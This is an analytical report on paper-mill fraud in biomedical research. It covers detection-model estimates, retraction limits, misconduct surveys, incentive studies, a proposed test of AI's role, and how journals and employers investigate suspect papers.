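| Retraction Watch papers | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Image experts' papers | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines. It had no information about those errors, so its flags seem to correspond to real problems.

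The share of cancer papers that were flagged rose from about 1% to more than 15% over two decades. It also rose in prestigious journals, exceeding 10% in 2022 among the top tenth by impact factor, so a promotion rule that requires publishing in a prestigious journal doesn't keep such papers out. Flagged papers were common in laboratory research and in work on gastric, bone and liver cancer, but made up less than 2% of papers in areas such as epidemiology and end-of-life care.

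The formula gives a true share of 6.7% with the error rates from the first test and 10.4% with those from the second. The second test's rates fit older papers better. With the first test's false-alarm rate of about 4%, the model should have flagged 4% of papers from the early 2000s by mistake alone, but it flagged only 1%. Using the less favourable error rates, Scancar and colleagues calculated that about 30% of the flags would be false if 10% of papers came from mills. They also cite an earlier estimate that mills produced 3% of papers in biology and medicine as a whole.

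All of these corrections depend on the presumed genuine papers. Scancar and colleagues chose them from four elite journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions, to avoid including undetected mill papers. Only 101 of the 2,202 came from Chinese institutions, all of them published in the elite journals. The tests therefore provide very little evidence of how often the model flags a genuine paper by an ordinary Chinese hospital doctor. Yet the model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers, compared with 20% of Iranian and 2% of American ones. If the false-alarm rate for genuine Chinese papers were 20% instead of 1%, the estimated share of mill papers in China would fall from about 40% to under 25%.

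Scancar and colleagues respond that the model wasn't simply flagging Chinese writing, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of the whole validation set. But about half of the validation set was genuine papers, mostly from elsewhere, so roughly 90% of the mill papers must have been Chinese. Missing papers at random would have given the same result. The model also left 64% of Chinese cancer papers unflagged, which is more reassuring. A manual check of a random sample of ordinary Chinese papers, which Scancar and colleagues suggest as future work, would do more to settle the matter.

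Flags peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Publishers may have started to reduce fraud, or PubMed may not have finished listing recent papers. Paper mills may also have switched to AI and abandoned the templates that the model had learned, in which case flags would fall while fraud continued to rise.

### Submissions stopped before publication

Publishers report that they intercept about 1,000 suspected paper mill submissions a month, or 12,000 a year, which is nearly as many as the retractions in the peak year. The checks therefore have some effect, but the number caught doesn't show how many fraudulent manuscripts got through, because those 1,000 could be almost all of the ones submitted or only a tenth of them.

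The figure also counts submissions, and mills sometimes send one manuscript to several journals at once. If three journals each stop the same paper, that counts as three interceptions, and a fourth journal may still publish it. The reported share of submissions that are mill papers ranges from 2% to 46% across journals, according to Scancar and colleagues. Some of that range must come from different ways of deciding what counts as a mill paper. Interception figures would be much more useful if publishers also reported how many manuscripts they screened, how many suspicions they later confirmed, and how many of the rejected papers appeared elsewhere.

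### Why retractions can't show how much fraud used AI

None of these measures shows what share of fraud involves generative AI. Retractions are particularly unsuitable because they lag so far behind publication. The 2023 peak in retractions consisted mainly of Hindawi papers, which had been out for a median of 480 days before retraction, so most were probably published before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Journals will need several more years to work through papers from 2025 and 2026.

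Retraction notices describe faults in a paper but seldom explain how the paper was produced. The most common reasons Oppenlaender found were unreliable results or conclusions (39%), involvement of a third party (36%) and plagiarism (31%), and many notices gave several. Any of these can occur with or without AI. A journal that finds invented data can retract the paper without establishing whether a person or a chatbot invented them. Retraction Watch labels 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions as having limited or no information.

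Even notices that do mention AI would give a biased sample, because clumsy fakes are the easiest to catch. If such notices doubled next year, the cause could be more AI fraud, a new disclosure policy, or editors getting better at spotting it. To get a better estimate, investigators would have to take a random sample of recent papers, ask for the original data, and find out how the authors had produced the fraudulent ones, which would often depend on a confession.

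### How far undetected papers travel

The fabricated Pharmakon network provides the most detailed evidence of how widely such papers can be cited while they remain in the databases. McIntosh and colleagues found that its 120 publications had collected 7,042 citations, and that only five had never been cited.

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026), a larger study, followed in August 2026. It examined nearly 2,000 publications and found that policy documents had cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12, and patents 480, or about a quarter. Guidelines cited the fewest, but a single guideline can affect the treatment of many patients. A citation doesn't prove influence, since a guideline may mention a study only to dismiss it.

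It is also unclear how many of the nearly 2,000 papers are unsound. Retraction Watch says they all have a coauthor who lists the network as an affiliation, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 publications that named it in the earlier study. The larger set may include other work by the same people, some of it honest. McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy and medical guidance. The three counts can't establish that without a comparison with similar genuine papers.

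McIntosh traced 278 of the network's authors and found that more than 90% continued to publish after the network became public knowledge in 2022. Of those traced, 23% had a link to a grant, as did nearly a quarter of the publications. The earlier study linked people on the network's papers to more than $117 million in public funding, although only a few of those people held grants. That total doesn't measure the money wasted on fraudulent papers, because the grants may have paid for sound research and some may have started before the network existed.

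A funder that vetted these applicants by their retractions would have found only three retracted network papers. McIntosh recommends that funders also check whom applicants publish with and whether their coauthors have any plausible reason to work together.

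## Testing whether the incentive causes the misconduct

An evaluation rule causes misconduct if an institution would have less misconduct in total under a rule that rewarded papers less, with everything else unchanged. If a hospital drops its publication quota and its doctors buy patents instead of papers, the quota affected what they bought but not whether they cheated.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) argues that a rule can do damage even when nobody responds to it. Researchers whose habits produce the most papers win the posts and train the next generation, so careless methods can spread even if everyone is sincere. This differs from the deliberate cheating for a reward that people who blame the rule usually have in mind. Abolishing a quota might stop people buying papers within a year or two, while the careless methods lasted until the staff turned over.

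### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Who should cheat most | What should happen when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation rule | People who gain most from one more paper | Misconduct falls among people whom the rule no longer covers |
| Poor training | People who don't know what is acceptable, whatever they stand to gain | Misconduct falls after good training, even if the quota stays |
| Weak enforcement | People who expect no punishment | Misconduct falls once punishment is likelier, though retractions may rise at first |
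| Journals that profit from acceptance | Authors who use those journals, whoever employs them | Misconduct falls, or moves elsewhere, when those journals reject more |
| Better detection without more fraud | Nobody in particular | Equally thorough checks find as much fraud in old papers as in new ones |

A simple comparison rarely separates the effect of incentives from other causes. *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (Sharma, 2024) found that about 60% of the retractions came from private institutions, and suggested that these institutions reward quantity over quality. They might also train their staff less well or check them less. The 60% figure is high only if private institutions publish much less than 60% of the papers.

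Some evidence supports each rival explanation. *Critical gaps in ethical publishing knowledge among researchers in China* found a "widespread lack of clarity" about ethical publishing among its 1,777 survey respondents, only 55.4% of whom had access to any training. Some thought it acceptable for an agent to write parts of a paper or add authors to it. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (Marcelino, 2026) cites an estimate that the fees authors pay to journals worldwide rose from $910 million in 2019 to $2.5 billion in 2023, although we can't tell from that growth how many of the accepted papers were fraudulent.

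Several explanations can also be true at once. In the formula for when buying a paper is worthwhile, the evaluation rule sets the paper's value, journals affect the chance of acceptance, and enforcement sets the chance of punishment. Weak enforcement won't tempt someone who has nothing to gain from a paper, so evidence that enforcement matters isn't evidence against an effect of the quota.

### What researchers admit

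*Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* (2024) surveyed junior doctors at 17 large hospitals in southwest China, and nearly half admitted to trading in papers or ghostwriting. The researchers asked teaching managers at the hospitals to forward a survey link to their residents. They collected 6,553 anonymous questionnaires between November 2022 and March 2023 and kept 6,200. This was a convenience sample, so the residents who answered may not be typical.

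The figure that attracts attention, 46.7%, comes from a single item that covered buying and selling papers, letting other people write them, and writing them for others, so it isn't the share of residents who bought a paper. A resident who had ghostwritten a paper for a senior colleague would count, and so would one who had paid a paper mill.

The answers also look suspiciously uniform. The share admitting to each of the survey's seven kinds of misconduct ranged only from 46.7% to 50.6%, with 49.0% admitting to falsifying or fabricating material. Since 53.7% admitted to at least one kind, about 87% of those people must have admitted to trading or ghostwriting.

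Careless answers could produce this pattern. The options ran from "never" to "four or more times", with "twice" in the middle. A resident who chose the middle option for every question would have admitted to every listed act of misconduct, and would also have scored below average on knowledge of research integrity and on how serious they thought the consequences of misconduct were. Residents who scored low on consequences did have about 20 times the odds of admitting misconduct. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) We can't tell from the published figures how many residents answered carelessly, but the figures do make 46.7% an unreliable estimate.

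The residents were asked whether they agreed with seven possible reasons for misconduct. Agreement ranged from 66.3% for researchers' lack of research ability to 62.0% for lack of integrity training, with the influence of the academic environment second at 65.7%. Lack of ability is compatible with the quota as an explanation, because a doctor who can't do research has no need to fake it unless something depends on a paper. The survey can't test whether the quota causes misconduct, because it didn't compare residents under strong and weak quotas.

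Surveys elsewhere have found far lower rates of fabrication and falsification. *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled seven surveys and found that 1.97% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once. *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (Roy and Edwards, 2023) surveyed 244 holders of a prestigious US graduate fellowship and found that 3.7% admitted research misconduct.

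The Dutch national survey in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* had 6,813 respondents. It used randomized response, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question truthfully or gives a preset answer. Nobody can tell what an individual did, but researchers can work out the overall rate because they know the odds. They estimated that in the previous three years, 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified data.

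### Whether people under pressure cheat more

The Dutch survey also measured publication pressure. Higher pressure was associated with 1.22 times the odds of frequently engaging in at least one questionable research practice, meaning conduct that falls short of fabrication but can still mislead. Just over half of the respondents did so. An odds ratio of 1.22 is equivalent to going from 51% to about 56%, a modest difference. Respondents who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had 0.62 times the odds of fabrication or falsification, as the enforcement explanation predicts.

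*Publish or be ethical?* (Paruzel-Czachura, Baran and Spendel, 2020) reports two Polish studies that address the claim about misconduct more directly. Scholars who felt more publication pressure were also more willing to commit misconduct in future, according to *Perceived publication pressure* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021). However, the studies measured intentions rather than actual misconduct, and somebody already tempted to cheat may notice pressure more or use it as an excuse.

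In other surveys, respondents explain misconduct in general. *Assessing research misconduct in Iran* found that 80.2% of medical academics thought pressure for tenure had a strong influence, and 60% said the same of insufficient punishment. In interviews reported by Semafor, Chinese academics who admitted falsifying data and bribing editors also cited institutional pressure. One faculty head had told staff who missed their publication targets to "leave as soon as possible". Other Chinese scientists objected that the interviewer had spoken to only a small sample. These accounts show that people blame pressure for misconduct, but to test whether it is the cause, we would also need to know how often people under the same pressure behave honestly.

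*Time, Quality, and Integrity* (Sørensen, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how pressure changes research, based on a reanalysis of 36 focus groups with 172 researchers in seven European countries. A Danish assistant professor whose institution awarded points for publications described looking for whatever data were easiest to get instead of returning for three months of fieldwork. A Dutch postdoc said people near the end of a contract might skip an extra check. Others described swapping places on author lists. A Dutch assistant professor feared that colleagues would remove inconvenient results, though maybe not commit "outright fraud".

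Most of this is evidence of rushed or shallow work, and little of it concerns fabrication. The researchers also blamed teaching and grant applications for their lack of time, so a university that abolished its publication targets would remove only part of the pressure. Some humanities scholars thought the targets had improved their field by making peer review more common. The interviews come from projects that ran between 2017 and 2022, so they can't show how people under pressure use AI now.

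### Fanelli's tests of pressure to publish

The strongest evidence against the pressure explanation comes from three studies led by Daniele Fanelli, which examined published papers instead of asking researchers about themselves. The earliest, *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015), compared 611 papers whose retraction notices appeared in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 papers from the same journals and issues. This matching removes most differences between fields, years and journal policies. The study also examined corrected papers, because a correction usually indicates an honest mistake, and whatever encourages fraud should not also encourage corrections.

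Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis*, got around the gaps in retraction data by using 8,138 *PLOS ONE* papers that specialists had checked by eye for duplicated images. Of these, 346 had problems, including 263 with an image that someone had shifted, rotated or altered. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever test gave the most interesting answer.

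| Factor | Risk of retraction (2015) | Risk of a manipulated image (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Country pays cash for papers | Higher in one of two main analyses | Higher |
| Papers decide careers | Same or slightly lower | Same or lower |
| Papers decide university funding | Same or lower | Same or lower |
| Author publishes a lot | Lower | No clear difference |
| Author is early in career | Higher | Higher |
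| National law on misconduct | Lower | Lower |
| Academic culture that encourages criticism | Lower | Lower |

The 2018 results showed large differences between countries. If 1% of papers by US first authors contained a manipulated image, the rate would be about 3% for China and nearly 5% for India.

Such differences can hide patterns among individuals, so *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) compared authors within the same country. It matched 293 of the papers with 586 others. In China and South Korea, which paid cash for papers, manipulated images were more common among productive authors early in their careers, highly cited authors, and authors at lower-ranked institutions. The study found no such pattern in other countries, where highly cited authors had a lower risk.

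Fanelli and colleagues conclude that these results count against pressure to publish as a general cause of misconduct but partly support "misaligned incentives", meaning rewards that make cheating worthwhile. Someone auditing an evaluation rule would count a cash bonus as an incentive too, so their findings support at least one version of the causal claim.

Every paper in the image studies came from *PLOS One*, and the lowest tier of Chinese universities paid about four times as much for a paper in that journal as the elite ones did. If the bonus drove the manipulation, the lowest tier should have had the most. Its risk was slightly higher than that of the elite universities, but the difference could easily be chance.

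The measures of pressure are weak too. Fanelli and colleagues sorted whole countries by their main incentive. They put China under cash rewards, but Chinese hospitals also tied promotion to papers, so the higher risk under "cash" may come partly from promotion rules. Fanelli and colleagues didn't assign India to any incentive category, even though it had the highest risk in the image study. In the 2022 study, 136 of the 146 problem papers from the two cash-paying countries came from China, so anything else that distinguishes China could explain the result.

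An author's output is an even worse measure of pressure. People who buy a paper to meet a threshold should often have short publication lists, since those with long ones have usually met it already. Fanelli and colleagues found that productive authors had fewer retractions. This counts against the idea that ambition makes prolific scientists cheat, but a threshold would produce the same pattern.

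The studies acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect and that they cover too few countries to separate incentives from policy and culture. Retractions from 2010 and 2011 and images from one journal are also weak evidence about today's trade in authorship slots.

### When the rules changed

A natural experiment avoids some of these problems. If a rule changes for one group at a known time, and that group's behaviour changes with it while a similar group's doesn't, training or culture is a less likely explanation.

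Britain's periodic assessments of university research, now called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), provide the closest thing to a test of whether the incentive causes misconduct. Universities submit publications by a deadline and receive funding according to the results. *Short-term incentives of research evaluations* (Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,597,272 publications around the deadlines. Citations and journal prestige dropped just before a deadline, and the drop reversed abruptly afterwards. Queen Mary University of London's *REF pushes academics to churn out lower quality research, new study shows* reports that papers from before a deadline were also more likely to be retracted, and that the same researchers published more steadily in years they spent abroad.

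The size of the effect depends on which papers are counted. Times Higher Education's *REF cycles ‘force academics to rush out poorer quality research’* (2018) reported on an earlier version of the research, which covered 190,963 publications that universities had submitted and found 35% more publications before the deadline and 12% fewer citations. But universities choose what to submit and may prefer recent work. Times Higher Education's *The REF is ruining UK research* reported an increase of only 4% across all journal papers by UK researchers, compared with the years after a deadline. Hill's *In response* (2018) disputed the earlier version, arguing that there was no evidence that the REF encouraged academics to rush out poorer work.

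The later evidence is hard to explain without the deadlines, since the quality of researchers' training doesn't rise and fall with them. But authors may be finishing papers a few months early, and hurried work can be retracted because of honest mistakes. The British evidence shows that an evaluation rule can change what people publish, but not that it makes them fabricate.

Turkey introduced a publication allowance for academics in 2015. Articles by Turkish authors in journals on a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers, which charge authors but do little reviewing, rose from 455 in the two years before the change to 1,045 in the two years after. Without a comparison country, these figures don't show whether the number would have risen anyway, and some of the articles may be honest research.

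Thailand tied financial rewards to publishing in journals ranked in the top quarter, which creates a sharp boundary between journals of almost equal standing. *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* (2026) uses that boundary and the country's 2019 university reform to study 149,402 papers from 2016 to 2025. If authors ignored the reward, the number of papers should change smoothly across the boundary. An unusual cluster just above it would suggest they were aiming for the reward. This method can show how a rule affects the choice of journal, but a cluster would not by itself show misconduct, because honest authors have just as much reason to aim for the reward.

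In China's 2020 reform, ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers, as Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reported. They also told institutions not to promote people solely on paper counts, and the pandemic disrupted research at the same time, so a simple comparison of misconduct before and after the reform would mix the effects of all three. Researchers could instead check whether misconduct fell most at universities that had paid the largest bonuses, using the policies that Quan and colleagues collected.

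Researchers would need a better measure of misconduct than retractions. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2024), in *Evaluation of research integrity policy*, studied the introduction of integrity policies across 31 Chinese provinces and regions from 2013 to 2022. The policies increased the number of retracted papers by about 10.8 overall and by 15.2 in central and western China, with no significant effect in the east or northeast. Retractions probably rose because institutions investigated more old papers, but someone who looked only at retractions might have concluded that the policies encouraged fraud.

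### A test for AI's part

To find out whether AI makes a quota more harmful, researchers could compare people under strong and weak quotas, before and after capable language models became available. They would calculate

(strong quota after − strong quota before) − (weak quota after − weak quota before)

Suppose fraudulent papers rise from 100 to 300 per 10,000 under strong quotas and from 50 to 100 under weak ones. The increases are 200 and 50, so the strong quota accounts for an extra 150, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The 150 excludes any increase that AI causes equally in both groups, so it doesn't measure AI's whole effect.

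Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to compare amounts or ratios. If fraud in the strong-quota group had gone from 100 to 200, it would have doubled in both groups, but the formula would still give an extra 50.

The test needs several kinds of data:

- The rule that each institution applied in each year, including any changes in enforcement.
- Each person's distance from the quota, because those who have already met it may have nothing to gain.
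- Several years of results from before late 2022, to check that the groups were on similar paths. The surge in NHANES papers, for example, began before ChatGPT.
- Random samples of papers from both periods, with the original data, checked by people who don't know which group an author belongs to.
- The number of researchers as well as papers, since AI may increase honest output and hide a rise in fraud per person.
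- Some evidence of AI use, such as drafts or records from the software.

The best comparison may be between colleagues at the same institution who still need a paper for promotion and those who already have enough, since both groups share the same training, managers and access to AI. If fraud rose much more among those who still needed a paper, the quota would be the most likely reason. But that group may also be younger and more willing to use AI, so researchers would have to compare people of similar age and experience.

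Recent changes at Chinese universities provide another kind of variation. In August 2025, Ocean University of China said it wouldn't apply the "up-or-out" rule, under which staff who miss promotion can lose their jobs, to the senior talent it was recruiting (Zou, 2025, *'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities*). Tongji University, by contrast, replaced permanent posts with periodic reviews that can end in dismissal (Times Higher Education, *'An earthquake in Chinese academia'*). Changes made after capable models became available could show the effect of a quota now that researchers have AI, but not how much AI added to it.

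The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 each supply only part of the comparison. The Thai study covers a change in incentives but doesn't measure AI use. Suchak and colleagues and Spick and colleagues tracked the growth of formulaic papers but didn't compare authors under different quotas. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use by country, but not by evaluation rule. None of these studies isolates AI's contribution to misconduct.

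A proper test would require thousands of papers. Suppose fraud affects 2% of papers in every group at first and rises to 4% only under strong quotas. Researchers would have to check about 1,900 papers in each of the four groups, or 7,600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If they used screening software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity instead of checking the data, they would need almost 29,000 papers in total. Software can screen that many, but its error rates may change as authors use AI to write, so researchers would still have to check a random sample from every group by hand.

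## Investigating a suspected paper mill

Most suspicions never lead anyone to check the original data. An inquiry usually starts with one odd paper and widens to a batch of similar ones. It ends with the journal making a decision about the paper and the author's employer making a separate one about the author.

| Step | Who can act | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Any reader | A reason to look further |
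| Search for related papers | Readers and publishers | Similarities that chance can't easily explain |
| Check of editors and reviewers | Mainly the publisher, which holds the review records | A pattern that is rare among other editors |
| Request for raw data | The journal can ask, and the employer can insist | A question that the data could answer |
| Decision on the paper | Editor and publisher | Good grounds for no longer trusting the paper |
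| Decision on the author | Employer | Evidence about that person (under US federal rules, that misconduct is more likely than not) |

### From one paper to a batch

Advertisements for authorship can point to a paper mill. Nick Wise, whose detective work has led to more than 850 retractions, saw a Facebook post selling the first, third and fifth author positions on a paper with the same title as a recently published article. He posted a screenshot on PubPeer, according to Retraction Watch.

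Images can also provide leads. The *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* retracted a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats whose images also appeared in 23 unrelated papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026). An investigator who finds a duplicated image can check the same authors' other work, which turned up more problem papers in nearly 40% of cases in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*. But this check can miss a mill's other papers, because its clients may never have met. In 2018, Jana Christopher, who worked for a scientific publisher, noticed suspiciously similar images of protein tests in several manuscripts whose authors had no obvious connection, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*.

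Richardson and colleagues, whose 2025 study found that suspected mill papers were increasing much faster than retractions, also mapped these connections. They linked 2,213 papers using 4,188 PubPeer reports, each identifying an image shared by two papers. The papers fell into 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622 papers, which a statistical method divided into smaller groups. They then used Shannon entropy to measure how widely each group was spread across years and publishers. For years, entropy is zero if every paper in a group comes from the same year and rises as the dates spread out.

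Nearly every group of papers that shared images was concentrated in a few years and at a few publishers, as it would be if a mill drew on one stock of images and placed the papers in batches. If authors had copied images on their own, the dates and publishers should have been fairly mixed. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers. A shared image doesn't establish that every paper in a group is fraudulent, since the earliest may be a genuine study whose images were copied into the others.

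### Who accepted the papers

Many journals don't disclose who accepted a paper, but *PLOS ONE* names the editor of each article. Richardson and colleagues used this information to test whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain. Their Poisson binomial test accounts for how many papers each editor handled and how many retractions there were in the years they worked, since both affect the number expected by chance.

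Suppose an editor accepts 100 papers during a period for which the journal's eventual retraction rate is 0.25%. The chance that three or more of them are retracted is about 0.2%, but if all 18,329 editors had handled 100 such papers, about 39 of them would have reached three by chance alone. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%.

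This left 22 editors with too many retractions and 33 with too many papers that readers had criticised on PubPeer. Richardson and colleagues also looked for authors whose papers went to these editors unusually often, and some of these authors were editors themselves. In all, they flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. About 6% of the articles these editors handled were retracted, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. Of the 45, 25 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

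The 30.2% is partly a product of the method, which selected editors by their retractions. *PLOS ONE* also retracts papers in series, so one inquiry can add dozens to an editor's total. The links between editors are stronger evidence. One group of editors, active from 2020 to 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to each other, and the journal has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted. But Richardson and colleagues couldn't tell whether a commercial mill was involved or only friends doing each other favours.

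Fast acceptance was a weaker sign. The test flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but only seven authors for using those editors unusually often. *PLOS ONE* had also at one time encouraged editors to be quick.

Publishers can also examine the reviews. *How to fight fake papers* describes six suspect papers in a psychology journal. For each one, the reviewers all submitted their reports at the same time, which never happened with the journal's other papers.

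### Asking for the raw data

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, treats requesting raw data as optional when editors suspect a paper mill. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) warns that editors can struggle to tell genuine files from fabricated ones without the institution's help, and that files from supposedly unrelated authors can look very similar. If the problem is a sold authorship slot or a fake review, the data may be irrelevant. Participants in a COPE (2020) discussion noted that authors under suspicion often supply manipulated raw data.

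An employer can check things that a journal can't, such as whether the hospital treated the patients or the laboratory bought the materials.

Public raw data can still be decisive, as in two cases that did not involve paper mills. A Chinese blogger drew attention to papers with abnormally similar raw data, and investigating editors found further discrepancies. On 30 July 2026 *Nature* journals retracted two of the papers, one from Tongji University and one from Nankai University, according to Caixin Global's *Nature Retracts Two Papers by Chinese Scientists Following Blogger’s Fraud Crusade* (2026).

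### The journal's decision

COPE advises editors to judge a batch of suspect papers as a whole. It says that patterns in the content, the authors' behaviour or the peer review are often enough to undermine trust without a "smoking gun", so a journal doesn't need to prove that a paper came from a mill. COPE's *Systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2021) recommends different actions depending on whether the editor's confidence is low, medium or high.

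Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that, under COPE's 2025 revision, a pending investigation by the author's employer should not delay a retraction. If an inquiry will take several months, the journal should publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while the question is still open. Andrew Grey, who has exposed many unreliable papers, welcomed the changes but wanted a deadline, since journals can take months to publish a notice after deciding to retract.

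In return for this lower standard, COPE tells journals not to blame individual authors unless an institution has made a finding against them.

Hindawi's retractions are the largest example of this approach. In September 2022 the publisher and its owner, Wiley, announced that they would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. They had found reviews with duplicated text, a few people who reviewed very many papers, and reviewers who replied implausibly fast. The inquiry then spread, and *Nature* reported that Hindawi accounted for more than 8,000 of the retractions in 2023. In its standard notice, Hindawi listed six warning signs, including incoherent content, inappropriate citations and manipulated peer review, and said its investigation had found one or more of them. It added that it had not investigated whether the authors knew.

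The notices were a sensible way to warn readers about thousands of papers quickly. But an employer that received one couldn't tell which of the six signs applied to that paper, or whether its doctor had done anything wrong.

Richardson and colleagues later ran their editor test on the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. They flagged 53 editors for accepting too many papers that were later retracted, six of them at more than one journal. Guest-edited special issues have continued to cause problems elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues* (2026) describes a critic who had reported 352 papers in the *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules*. Only one was among the papers the journal retracted for manipulated peer review. Readers see images and text while publishers see the review records, so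 each may find papers the other misses.

### When a database removes the journal

Database owners can also deindex a journal, but mills can switch to other journals. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a firm that offers to arrange publication, lists the journals in which it can guarantee publication. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of ARDA's website to reconstruct the list, which grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In total, 188 journals appeared on it at some point.

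In 2020, ARDA listed 39 journals that were in Scopus's database. Scopus later deindexed 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. In May 2021, a group of journals that Scopus had removed in 2020 or 2021 disappeared from ARDA's site, and new journals replaced them. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping".

The researchers also examined five of the journals closely and found that between 34% and 98.7% of the articles in each were outside the journal's subject. One journal on HIV care had published a paper about roasting hazelnuts. Being on a mill's list doesn't prove that a journal's editors cooperate, so an auditor who recognises a listed journal should look at what it publishes.

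### The employer's decision

An employer has to establish what a particular person did. Under the US rules for publicly funded health research, administered by the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), an institution must prove misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) and show that it was more than an honest mistake. In the earlier screening example, a flagged paper had a 49% chance of being fraudulent. That falls just short of the standard, and it doesn't show which of the six authors knew of any fraud.

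The revised rules apply to cases that began in 2026 or later. An institution now has 90 days instead of 60 to decide through an inquiry whether a full investigation is justified, and 180 days instead of 120 to complete the investigation, according to a policy summary by Cal Poly Humboldt (2026). The federal definition of misconduct doesn't mention authorship trading, so a university may need its own rules to punish someone who bought authorship of a genuine study.

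COPE's *Guidance for when institutions are contacted by journals* (2024) asks institutions to tell the journal as soon as they confirm a breach. Because institutions have a conflict of interest in these cases, Richardson and colleagues want separate bodies to handle detection, investigation and punishment.

Jining First People's Hospital in eastern China went further than the journals. In late 2021, after an internal investigation, it sanctioned 35 researchers, mostly young doctors, over papers with fraudulent data and images from paper mills. The hospital barred them from research funding for five or six years, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deteriorating environment*. It also blocked their promotion for at least a year. Retraction Watch's *Chinese hospital sanctioned at least 35 scientists for research misconduct* (2022) adds that some coauthors' employers imposed similar penalties, while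 others only issued a public reprimand.

The hospital's report covered 15 papers. By September 2022, journals had retracted six and attached expressions of concern to another six. The other three had no notice, so their readers had no way to know that the hospital had disciplined the authors.

Those 15 were only a small part of the problem. According to a *Nature* analysis cited by Pesquisa FAPESP, the hospital had more than 100 retractions between 2014 and 2024, or 5% of its papers, the highest share of any institution in the world. An investigation that starts from a list of known papers can miss most of the others, so an employer that finds one purchased paper should check the rest of that department's output.

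### Five years at *Bioengineered*

The journal *Bioengineered* illustrates how slowly even a willing publisher can work through a batch.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Submissions and requests to change author lists surge, and the editors start investigating |
| Early 2022 | Retractions begin |
| 2024 | Web of Science puts the journal on hold |
| Spring 2025 | Web of Science deindexes it, after 86 retractions |
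| July 2025 | The publisher suspends new submissions, with over 1,000 articles marked "under investigation" |
| October 2026 | The journal retracts another 119 papers |

The first clue was that several authors asked to change the author lists of submitted and even accepted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup*. Such requests can have honest reasons, such as a reviewer asking for an experiment that needs another specialist, but these would hardly explain a sudden surge. Taylor & Francis concluded in its *Publisher note* (2025) that a mill might have targeted the journal, and described replacing editors, screening all new submissions and hiring more investigators.

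An outside team led by René Aquarius, a biomedical scientist at Radboud University, found signs of duplicated or manipulated images in a quarter of the articles they examined, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports 119 retractions. Together with the earlier 86, they equal about a fifth of the articles marked as under investigation.

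Other journals have acted on the same kind of evidence. *Science of the Total Environment* retracted 165 papers in 2026, most for suspicious authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026).

### Tortured phrases

Before chatbots, people who wanted to hide copied text often ran it through software that replaced words with synonyms. The software didn't recognise technical terms, so "breast cancer" could become "bosom peril". Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) describes a tool that searches for these tortured phrases, built by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse. A later count presented at the Peer Review Congress found 20,066 affected articles from 2005 to 2024.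 The count included articles with at least five such phrases, and those with fewer if a person judged them problematic, which gives some protection to an author who merely translated a term badly.

In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac and his colleagues looked for evidence beyond the phrases themselves. They read several suspect papers closely and found copied text and images, references to literature that didn't exist, and mentions of theorems that the papers didn't contain.

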